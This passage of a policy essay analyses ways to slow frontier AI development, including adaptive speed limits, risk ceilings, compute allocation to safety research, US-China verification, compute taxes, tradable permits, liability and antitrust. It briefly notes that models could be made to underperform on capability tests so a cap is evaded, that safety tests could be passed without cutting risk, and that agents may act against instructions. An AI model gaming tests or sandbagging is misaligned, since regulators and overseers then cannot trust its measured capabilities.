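Even if firms take five years to adapt to AI, they don't need another five for each new model. A firm that starts reorganising its work in 2027 can use the best model available then and skip the earlier ones. Slow adaptation therefore reduces the losses from a delay in the first years but doesn't eliminate them.

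### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a limit that can respond to what people learn along the way, which a limit set decades ahead cannot do. In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody is certain which. People learn more as a firm develops or uses it on a larger scale, and also as time passes. The firm can raise the level of the technology but cannot lower it. It ignores part of the harm to society or captures too much of the gain, so it takes more risk than society would.

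The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows at each date. The cap at each date is the level on that path. The firm may choose any level up to the cap.

Suppose a technology would bring society a benefit of 1 a year if it is safe and a loss of 3 a year if it is not, with a 20 per cent chance that it is unsafe. Introducing it now yields 0.2 a year on average, or 0.4 over two years. If waiting a year shows whether it is safe, society can introduce it in the second year only if it is, which yields 0.8 on average. The regulator therefore sets the cap at zero in the first year and raises it in the second if the technology proves safe. A firm that received the full benefit but bore only a third of the harm would expect to gain 1.2 by starting at once and 0.8 by waiting, so it would not wait unless the cap forced it to.

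Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this adaptive speed limit.

- It gives society the best guaranteed result in the worst case, whatever the firm's appetite for risk and however the firm learns, as long as the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. A firm that stays below the cap does so because bad news may still arrive, and that caution benefits society too.
- If the technology has a finite number of levels, the limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later, whatever happens.

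These results are strong, but they assume that the regulator can observe the level of the technology and enforce the cap perfectly. For AI, the level might be a score on a set of tests, and a developer could make its models underperform on them. The results also assume a single firm with no domestic or foreign rivals, and a regulator that never loses tax revenue or hears that another country is about to take the lead. The second theorem therefore does not show that a real government would keep the limit.

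### A ceiling on risk with a deadline

A government that worries about rivals will want to limit both the danger from AI and the delay to its development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines when it can promise to limit both. The answer depends on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, which nobody has measured. Gan uses a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's example, so the results below are not forecasts.

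As in Gan's model of racing companies, development at full speed takes 18 months and half of the compute goes to capability research. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research and 45 per cent to serving customers. The government limits the three companies' combined hazard to about 4.9 per cent a month and allows no milestone to be delayed by more than 12 months.

Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety research. The total is about 17 months, which is within the 30-month deadline. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 34 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

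Gan's way of keeping both relies on the growth of compute.

1. For the first year, the developer puts all its compute into safety research.
2. Compute doubles every six months, so after a year the developer has four times as much.
3. It can now repeat the research it would have done at full speed with one eighth of its compute instead of one half, because an eighth of the larger amount is the same number of chips.
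4. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late, and seven eighths of the compute is free for safety research or customers.

The government can choose how to divide the spare compute and can shorten the first phase. Gan measures the cost as lost service value, an estimate of what the models' services are worth to customers.

| Scenario result | All spare compute goes to safety | Cheapest version if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes |
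|---|---|---|
| Length of the first phase | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| Compute afterwards | 12.5% research, 87.5% safety | 21% research, 40% safety, 39% customers |
| Time without any service to customers | 30 months | 7.5 months |
| Service value lost over two years | 100% | 52% |
| Service value lost over five years | 13% | 4.1% |
| Lowest productivity of safety research at which it works | 69% of Gan's assumption | 100% |
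| Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | 8% | 8% |

The five-year losses look small because Gan assumes that services improve very fast, so most of their five-year value comes after the slowdown has ended, but a company has to survive until then. A company with the $210 billion in cash and $110 billion a year in costs assumed earlier for Anthropic would run out of money after about 23 months without sales, seven months before it could serve customers again. A 7.5-month gap in sales would cost it about $69 billion, which it could afford if its customers came back.

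Developers learn less about safety during a pause that protects sales. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows at about twice its usual rate if the compute freed from research goes to safety, and at half its usual rate if all compute goes to serving customers. The result that a developer needs only one-eighth of its compute to repeat its research also depends on investors continuing to pay for new chips during the slowdown. If compute only doubled in the year, the developer would need a quarter of it.

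Investors might prefer minimum compute shares to a risk ceiling because the shares make dates more predictable. If safety research turned out to be half as productive as expected, Gan's ceiling would delay development by 25 months instead of 12. With fixed shares, the dates would stay the same but the risk would be higher.

### Where the compute for safety should come from

A government that wants more safety research can take compute for it from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two by how much service customers lose for each reduction in risk. Taking compute from customers reduces service immediately, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the time when that research is finished and its chips can serve customers.

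In the baseline scenario, taking compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from elsewhere if customers would receive more than 63.5 per cent of compute once research is finished. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the service they would have had during development, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. With a lower initial risk of 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

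When research already takes more than about 64 per cent of compute, a developer should take compute for safety from research rather than from customers, because a small cut to research then causes little delay. In the model, moving five percentage points of compute out of research slows progress by about 5 per cent if research has half of the compute, and by 3.5 per cent if it has 73 per cent. Gan reports that at least 73 per cent of one frontier developer's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If most of that was capability research, the developer should take compute for safety from research, as a rule that protects sales would also require.

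### Prices and valuations

The same accounts suggest that the developer could sell much more. If at most 27 per cent of its compute serves paying customers, a 70 per cent minimum would let it sell about 2.6 times as much. If it found buyers for all that compute, it could cut its price by up to 61 per cent without losing revenue. Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute had historically exceeded supply, according to Gan, but also warned that some of its infrastructure might not suit other uses. Some of the remaining 73 per cent may already serve people who use the models for free.

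Prices would probably fall, because all the developers would offer more capacity at once while their models stayed the same. Developers not covered by the rule would also keep improving their models. If Anthropic had to match the price of Moonshot's half-price model, it would lose most of the 61 per cent. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up with the best American models if those stopped improving. Sales of existing models could therefore support a developer well for about a year, but much less well through a five-year slowdown.

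Continued sales also do not protect the part of a share's price that depends on expected future sales. A two-year stop in dividend growth would take less than a tenth off the price of the $200 share described earlier. If investors expect the dividend to grow by 2.5 per cent a year for ever instead of 5, the price falls by a third, to $133. A slowdown with a believable end date therefore costs shareholders much less than one without. A limit that ends only when AI is safe fits the danger best, but it is the hardest kind to finance because it cannot give shareholders such a date.

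### Danger from models already in use

Customers can misuse existing models, and agents can act against their instructions, so a rule that allows sales leaves some of the danger in place. In the risk-ceiling scenario, Gan assumes that half of the danger at full speed is state risk, which slower development increases. If safety research achieved nothing in the extra time, minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a 21-month lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points.

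These figures may understate the problem, because in the scenario a model's danger depends on how capable it is and how long it is available, but not on how much people use it. A rule that more than doubled the compute serving customers would also give them more opportunities to misuse models.

A pause in which all compute serves customers reduces risk only if it starts before about month 15 of the 18. After that, the latest model is so dangerous that keeping it available for another month adds more risk than the month's learning removes. The government would then have to limit sales too, and the developer would lose the income meant to fund it through the pause.

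### If a foreign rival keeps going

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It expects that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted development, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods, which would stop improving. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

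Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses these estimates in a model of two countries. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 per cent. The chance falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for a year and continues its safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause. An agreement therefore adds little to a one-year pause, but it matters for longer ones because a leader that pauses alone for more than a year loses its lead. A two-year pause by both countries lowers the chance to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere, but the chance is 79 per cent if the other country carries on to the end.

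A foreign rival also changes which rule works best. The common rule in Gan's model of racing companies slows research so much that a foreign rival would overtake after about 14 months. If the rival races, fixed shares close to the AI Futures Project's, with 5 per cent for research and 25 per cent for safety, cut the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 41 per cent. A lag instead raises it to 87 per cent, and a risk ceiling, the rule the AI Futures Project prefers, raises it to 97 per cent. Both slow the leader most near the end, which gives the rival time to build equally dangerous models with less safety research. The group's proposal would relax the cap if China sped up, which should reduce this problem.

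### Verification between states

The AI Futures Project recommends an agreement between the United States and China to slow development for longer. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan, the plan includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, during which inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." He argues that people can enjoy the growth AI brings only if they avoid its dangers.

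The closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear forces, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Gan cites an American assessment of START's verification that treated detecting a violation and having time to respond as separate problems. In Gan's model, which is about the time to respond, a country gets 2.5 (in arbitrary units) if both countries pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it.

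1. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring. At the assumed cost, that buys enough monitoring to uncover a secret programme at an average rate of 0.056 times a month.
2. If the other country uncovers the cheating in time, it resumes its own research, and the cheater gets only 1.0. With *w* months in which to respond, monitoring deters cheating if the monthly rate is at least ln(2.2/1.5) / *w*, or 0.383 / *w*. The 2.2 is what successful cheating adds to the value of a race, and the 1.5 is what cooperation adds.
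3. At the start, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up, so a rate of 0.032 is enough. Monitoring that uncovers cheating in time only 32 per cent of the time already makes it a bad bet.
4. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.
5. Once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. This happens at month 18.9.

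| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Resuming research takes a month after cheating is found | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or much larger gains from cooperation than in this example. Gan chose the values for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. When Gan uses the catastrophe risks from the AI Futures Project's example instead, cooperation holds only between months 6 and 10. Before month 6, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than resume its research, so its threat to do so would not deter cheating. Even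 with good monitoring, both countries might still race because each expects the other to.

Some of the technology for inspections is already available. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they tried seriously. They would have to install special hardware in data centres and build a shared facility that both sides trusted to check computations without revealing secrets. The AI Futures Project warns that without such preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, which would end most of the sales that the domestic rules are meant to protect.

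Building more data centres supports growth and gives developers more computing power to sell during a pause. In Gan's model, it also shortens the time each country has to respond to cheating. Governments that want a long agreement may therefore have to limit data centre construction as well as research, and accept more of the economic loss that these rules are designed to avoid.

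## Policies that change who gains from speed

Under a rule that limits research, a developer can still gain by going faster, so it has a motive to cheat or to lobby against the rule. Governments could try to weaken that motive by changing what developers and their investors gain from speed or lose by waiting.

### Taxes on compute and AI use

A tax slows research by making some of it unprofitable. Suppose an experiment needs $100 million of compute and a developer expects it to bring in $110 million. A 20 per cent tax on compute raises the cost to $120 million, and the developer drops the experiment. Investors who expect less profit from new models then put less money into data centres.

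Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, compare several things a government could tax. A tax on each token covers the use of finished models but misses most of the training that produces new ones. It could encourage research, because serving customers would become less profitable while research cost the same. It would also reduce the sales that a developer needs during a slowdown.

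A tax on buying data centre compute would cover both training and running AI models, but large developers could avoid it by building their own data centres. Faivre and Cen suggest also taxing developers' use of their own compute, at a fixed amount per unit.

Electricity is easy to measure but makes up only a small part of the cost of AI. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti considers a levy of $2 per megawatt-hour on a large campus that supplies OpenAI. It would raise at most $20 million a year, or about 4 per cent of the campus's power bill. If the campus sold $20 billion of compute a year, a levy would have to be about $200 per megawatt-hour to add 10 per cent to the price of compute, roughly four times the cost of the electricity.

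Faivre and Cen acknowledge that firms may treat a tax as a fee and carry on. This is especially likely in a race. If staying ahead of a rival is worth another $50 million to the developer in the first example, it runs the experiment and pays the tax. The government can raise the rate, but a rate high enough to slow a race could leave developers short of cash for their compute bills.

Returning the revenue to the companies would reduce this problem. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce what those workers can spend on all the firms' products. In the model, a tax on automation, set at the right rate and returned to firms as lump sums, gives each firm the same profit it would have earned if all the firms had cooperated.

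A similar tax could apply to capability research. Suppose three developers each spend $40 billion a year on research compute and pay a 25 per cent tax, or $10 billion. If the government returns the revenue in equal shares, each gets back what it paid. If one developer then halves its research spending, it pays $5 billion and gets back $8.3 billion. The disadvantage is that people harmed by AI receive nothing.

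A tax could also push training abroad. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez) proposes taxing AI where customers use it instead of where the models run. This protects tax revenue but does little to slow training, because it still taxes tokens. A tax on training would work best if the few countries with enough advanced chips adopted it together.

Faivre and Cen point out that American tax bills have a procedural advantage. The Senate can pass major budget measures by a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. President Trump could still veto a compute tax.

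### Dearer compute and subsidies for safety

More expensive compute does not always make AI safer, because developers need compute for safety work too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their compute between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. Three numbers determine the result: *α* is how strongly safety responds to compute spent on it, *β* is how strongly performance responds, and *θ* is how much better performance makes safety harder to achieve. If all developers are alike, a higher price for compute improves safety only when

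*θ* > *α* / *β*.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, a developer has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a rise in the price of compute leads it to halve its compute for both purposes. If *θ* is 1.5, the chance of disaster falls to about 17 per cent, because a less capable model is easier to control. If *θ* is 0.5, the chance rises to about 23 per cent. Advocates of pacing believe that safety becomes much harder as models improve, which implies a high *θ*, but nobody has measured *θ* for frontier models.

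Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising compute for a single developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger by narrowing the gap between developers. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than the others often makes the outcome worse, so the government would have to choose the right company and support it heavily.

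Governments could subsidize safety work without choosing a winner, for example by offering free compute for published safety research or lower taxes for developers whose models do well on safety tests. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may learn to pass such tests without reducing the underlying risk. Published research is harder to fake, though a developer might use free compute for work it would have done anyway.

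### Tradable permits

A government can tax compute, which sets the price and lets developers choose how much to buy, or issue tradable permits, which set the amount and let the market determine the price. Permits are part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls a recommendation, not a prediction. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan's main terms. Participating countries would cap the production of robots and compute, auction the permits, let companies trade them, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

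Suppose two firms, A and B, want compute. After the cost of chips and power, the first unit is worth $20 billion to A and $12 billion to B, and each further unit is worth $2 billion less to a firm than its last one. Without a cap, A would use 10 units and B would use 6. The government caps the total at 10 units and gives each firm 5 permits, each allowing one unit.

1. With 5 units each, another unit is worth $10 billion to A and $2 billion to B, so both gain if B sells permits to A.
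2. They trade until another unit is worth the same to both. A then has 7 permits, B has 3, and the price is $6 billion.
3. A has paid $12 billion for two units worth $16 billion to it. B has given up units worth $8 billion. Each gains $4 billion.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 units, $100 billion | 6 units, $36 billion | Nothing |
| Free permits, no trading | 5 units, $75 billion | 5 units, $35 billion | Nothing |
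| Free permits with trading | 7 units, $79 billion | 3 units, $39 billion | Nothing |
| Auctioned permits | 7 units, $49 billion | 3 units, $9 billion | $60 billion |

B earns more with free permits than with no cap. Free permits can therefore win over some companies that a cap would otherwise hurt, but the public gives up the $60 billion that an auction would raise.

Permits also limit the total more reliably than a tax when the race intensifies. Suppose fear of falling behind makes every unit worth $4 billion more to both firms. The price of a permit rises from $6 billion to $10 billion, but the total stays at 10 units. Under a tax of $6 billion per unit, the firms would increase their total from 10 units to 14.

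A government that auctions permits can earn more by tightening the cap. In the example, lowering the cap from 10 units to 8 raises the price to $8 billion a unit and revenue from $60 billion to $64 billion, but revenue falls if the cap goes below 8. A government that owns AI shares loses money when a slowdown lowers their price. Senator Sanders has proposed a public fund that would hold such shares, financed by a one-time tax on large AI companies based on their shares.

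The choice between saving the revenue and paying it out is political, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). Saving it gives the public a stake in the automated economy, while paying it out reduces inequality sooner. Paying it out would probably make a slowdown easier to maintain, unless the government invested the savings outside AI.

The dividend in Plan A depends on extraordinary growth. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable commentary, puts it at $45,000 in 2032. Paying that much to all of the roughly 340 million Americans would cost about $15 trillion, half of present GDP. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by then. Policymakers who slowed AI in 2027 could not count on a dividend close to that size.

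People who no longer work might also doubt that such payments would last. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* discusses this fear and replies that developed countries already make large transfers to elderly and disabled people.

According to the commentary, countries would have difficulty agreeing on their shares of the permits. Equal permits per person would reduce China's lead in robots, but the United States would object to shares based on how many robots each country already has. Countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The commentary suggests leaving robots out of the first agreement, which seems sensible because advanced chips are easier to define and count. Ordinary consumer chips could eventually become a loophole. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that permits or design changes for these chips would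 be considered under Plan A if production were on course to roughly double.

Growiec and colleagues compare permits to a tax on robots and compute that funds a basic income. They think permits are harder to evade because companies must buy them before they build. But permits do not determine how companies use the compute. The firm that values speed most will buy the most permits, and if it buys them because it ignores the danger, trading makes the outcome less safe. A limit on how many permits one firm may hold, or a separate limit on research, would reduce this problem.

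### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, so investors should subtract the expected payments from its profits. Suppose releasing a model now carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, and three more months of testing would halve that chance, cutting the expected damage from $20 billion to $10 billion. A company that had to pay for all the damage would wait if the delay cost less than $10 billion.

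A company with $200 billion in assets cannot pay $2 trillion. Its expected payment is only $2 billion, and testing would reduce that by $1 billion. If the delay cost $3 billion, the company would release the model immediately, although society would be better off if it waited. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Its shareholders can lose their shares but not their other wealth. Liability can work well for harm on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but it works badly for the catastrophes that a slowdown is supposed to prevent, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue.

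Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for part of this risk in advance. If the law required $500 billion of cover, a fair premium in the example would be $5 billion, and testing would save the company $2.5 billion. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the company's work. However, they would struggle to provide that much cover for a single event, and they have no record of similar losses to base a premium on.

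Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and later amendments, owners of American nuclear reactors must buy insurance and help pay for a serious accident at any other owner's reactor. Together, the insurance and these contributions provide about $16 billion. The Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at nearly $200 billion. The American law limits what owners must pay, so the public would bear much of a loss that large. Still, a similar shared fund for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

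The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, insurance leaves $1.5 trillion of the possible damage uncovered, an expected loss of $15 billion. If near misses are ten times as likely as the disaster, charging the company $150 billion for each one makes it bear that $15 billion too. If testing also halves the chance of a near miss, the company now saves the full $10 billion by waiting.

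Charging punitive damages for near misses is the best answer to the problem of limited assets, because the company can pay while it is still solvent. But the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, a charge of $150 billion would be 1,500 times the harm. The proposal would probably need new legislation, and judges would have to estimate how close each accident came to disaster.

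### Customers who pay for safety

Business customers may pay for safer models because accidents cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might offer customers bad legal advice. One developer sells the agencies its model, and both the developer and the agencies can invest in making it safer.

Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, which then have to spend more to keep up. The developer may spend too little because it has to share the benefit with its customers. Suppose safety work costs the developer $10 million and saves customers $15 million. If bargaining over the price gives the developer half of the savings, it would receive $7.5 million, which is less than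 the work costs, so it would not do the work.

In the model, a minimum safety standard would raise spending. Tsoy cautions that a very strict standard could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Customer demand can pay for some safety work without reducing growth, but Tsoy's model covers only smaller failures and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency has little reason to pay more for an AI model because its developer is less likely to lose control of a future one, since most of the benefit would go to other people. A government could buy only from developers that meet safety standards, but it would have to buy enough to influence them.

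### Sharing the prize

Much of the racing in Gan's model comes from competition for a prize. Suppose the first of three developers to finish earns $900 billion and the others earn $300 billion each, so that finishing first is worth an extra $600 billion. If the developers agreed to share the prize, that difference would shrink and finishing first would matter less.

- Under a windfall commitment, each company promises to give the public half of any profit above $300 billion. The winner keeps $600 billion, and finishing first is worth only $300 billion more.
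- If the same money goes into a pool that the three developers share equally, the winner ends up with $700 billion and the others with $400 billion each. Finishing first is again worth $300 billion more, but the industry keeps all its profit.

Investors would prefer the pool, while a government might demand the public share in return for allowing an agreement. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend from concentrated AI wealth. Such a dividend would also give countries without a leading developer a reason to support the arrangement.

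The main difficulty is enforcing a promise about profits that may arrive years later, when the winner could be extremely powerful. Contracts would be easiest to agree on now, while no developer can be sure of winning and each might value insurance against losing, though the current favourite has the least reason to sign. OpenAI's 2018 charter went further, promising to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, but it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified.

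With cross-ownership, companies share profits by owning stock in each other rather than by promising to share them. Google, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic. Suppose two developers each own a fifth of the other, and the first to finish earns $900 billion while the second earns $300 billion. Finishing first is then worth $360 billion more than finishing second, compared with $600 billion more without cross-ownership. But companies that share profits also have less reason to compete on price. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found in 2018 that investors owning shares in competing airlines had made tickets 3 to 7 per cent more expensive in the United States, though other economists dispute this.

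Plan A would make companies share their research instead of their profits, which would weaken the race as in Gan's model. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that leading companies would object to losing market share, and the arrangement would fail if anyone could run a large secret project.

### Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

Companies could agree to slow down together. American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output, because such agreements can raise their profits at customers' expense. Suppose two developers each spend $30 billion a year on research, mostly to win customers from each other. If both halve their spending and keep their customers, each makes $15 billion more in annual profit, but customers wait longer for better models and may pay more for the existing ones.

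Safety concerns are a weak defence in US antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Joint safety standards are easier to defend than an agreement among AI firms to limit the speed of development.

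Congress could grant the waiver Amodei has requested. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, although private plaintiffs could still sue. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can approve certain voluntary agreements for national defence, which gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Any approval would depend on an administration that has so far refused a slowdown. The companies do not need special permission to lobby together for a common rule.

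Critics call such plans protectionism because incumbents could write standards that only they can afford to meet, then use revenue from existing models to outlast newcomers. Faivre and Cen similarly worry that well-resourced companies could shape taxes to protect themselves. But a rule can be worth having even if incumbents profit from it, as with the limits on CFCs.

Several measures would make a pacing agreement less protectionist. It could apply only to the largest training projects, so that newcomers could grow. It could expire unless the government renewed it, and forbid the companies to discuss prices. The government could also auction permits or tax the companies' windfall. Critics would have good reason to suspect companies that supported pacing only if they could keep the windfall.

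### Compensation and support for demand

Compensating the owners of chips and data centres for their losses gives them less reason to fight a slowdown. Germany's payments to nuclear companies are a precedent, but promising compensation in advance can encourage people to build too much. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and would earn $13 billion in present value, unless a slowdown left it empty. If the chance of such a slowdown is 30 per cent, the expected earnings are $9.1 billion, which is less than the cost, so nobody builds it. If the government promises to refund half the cost of an empty data centre, the builder can expect another $1.5 billion, for a total of $10.6 billion, and goes ahead.

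To avoid this, a government could pay only for projects that were under way before it announced the policy, and cover only part of their cost. It could also rent the idle chips for safety research, so that taxpayers would get research in return for some of the money.

Electricity contracts also affect who bears the loss. Ohio requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of their reserved power capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects households from paying for unused power lines but makes an empty data centre more expensive for its owner. Faivre and Cen report that critics find flaws in the protection.

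To help the wider economy, Congress could send money directly to households. By the earlier estimate, a joint fall in AI spending and share prices would cut growth by 1.4 percentage points, or roughly $420 billion in a $30 trillion economy. A payment of about $1,200 to every American would replace that spending if people spent all of it. If they saved half, the payment would have to be twice as large.

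Such payments would increase government debt and could raise inflation. But the slowdown would reduce spending, so payments of the right size need not add to total demand. Households would buy different things, however, so an electrician who had been building data centres might still need help finding other work. Congress could pass the law in advance and let payments begin when unemployment rose by a set amount. Paying households instead of data centre owners would avoid rewarding overbuilding.

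The incompatibility argument has four premises: investors pay for rapid progress, states rely on the resulting growth, a slowdown would hurt both, and those who lose enough would block or evade it. The table shows which premise each policy addresses.

| Policy | Premise it addresses | Effect if it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | First | Makes fast research less profitable | Racing firms may pay and carry on |
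| Compute tax returned to firms | First and third | Rewards slower research without draining the industry's cash | People harmed by AI receive nothing |
| Safety subsidy | Third | Pays part of the cost of being careful | A small subsidy to one developer may intensify the race |
| Auctioned permits with a dividend | Second and fourth | Gives the state and citizens income from a cap | Countries must agree on shares |
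| Liability and insurance | First | Makes investors bear expected harm | Losses can exceed what anyone can pay |
| Customer demand for safety | Third | Lets developers earn money from safety | Customers pay little to prevent catastrophes |
| Windfall commitments and cross-ownership | First and fourth | Reduces the reward for arriving first | The favourite may refuse, and prices may rise |
| Agreement between firms | Fourth | Removes the fear that a rival will speed up | Needs legal permission and may protect incumbents |
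| Compensation for data centres | Third and fourth | Reduces owners' losses | A promise in advance encourages overbuilding |
| Payments to households | Second and third | Replaces lost spending | Cannot replace delayed gains in productivity |
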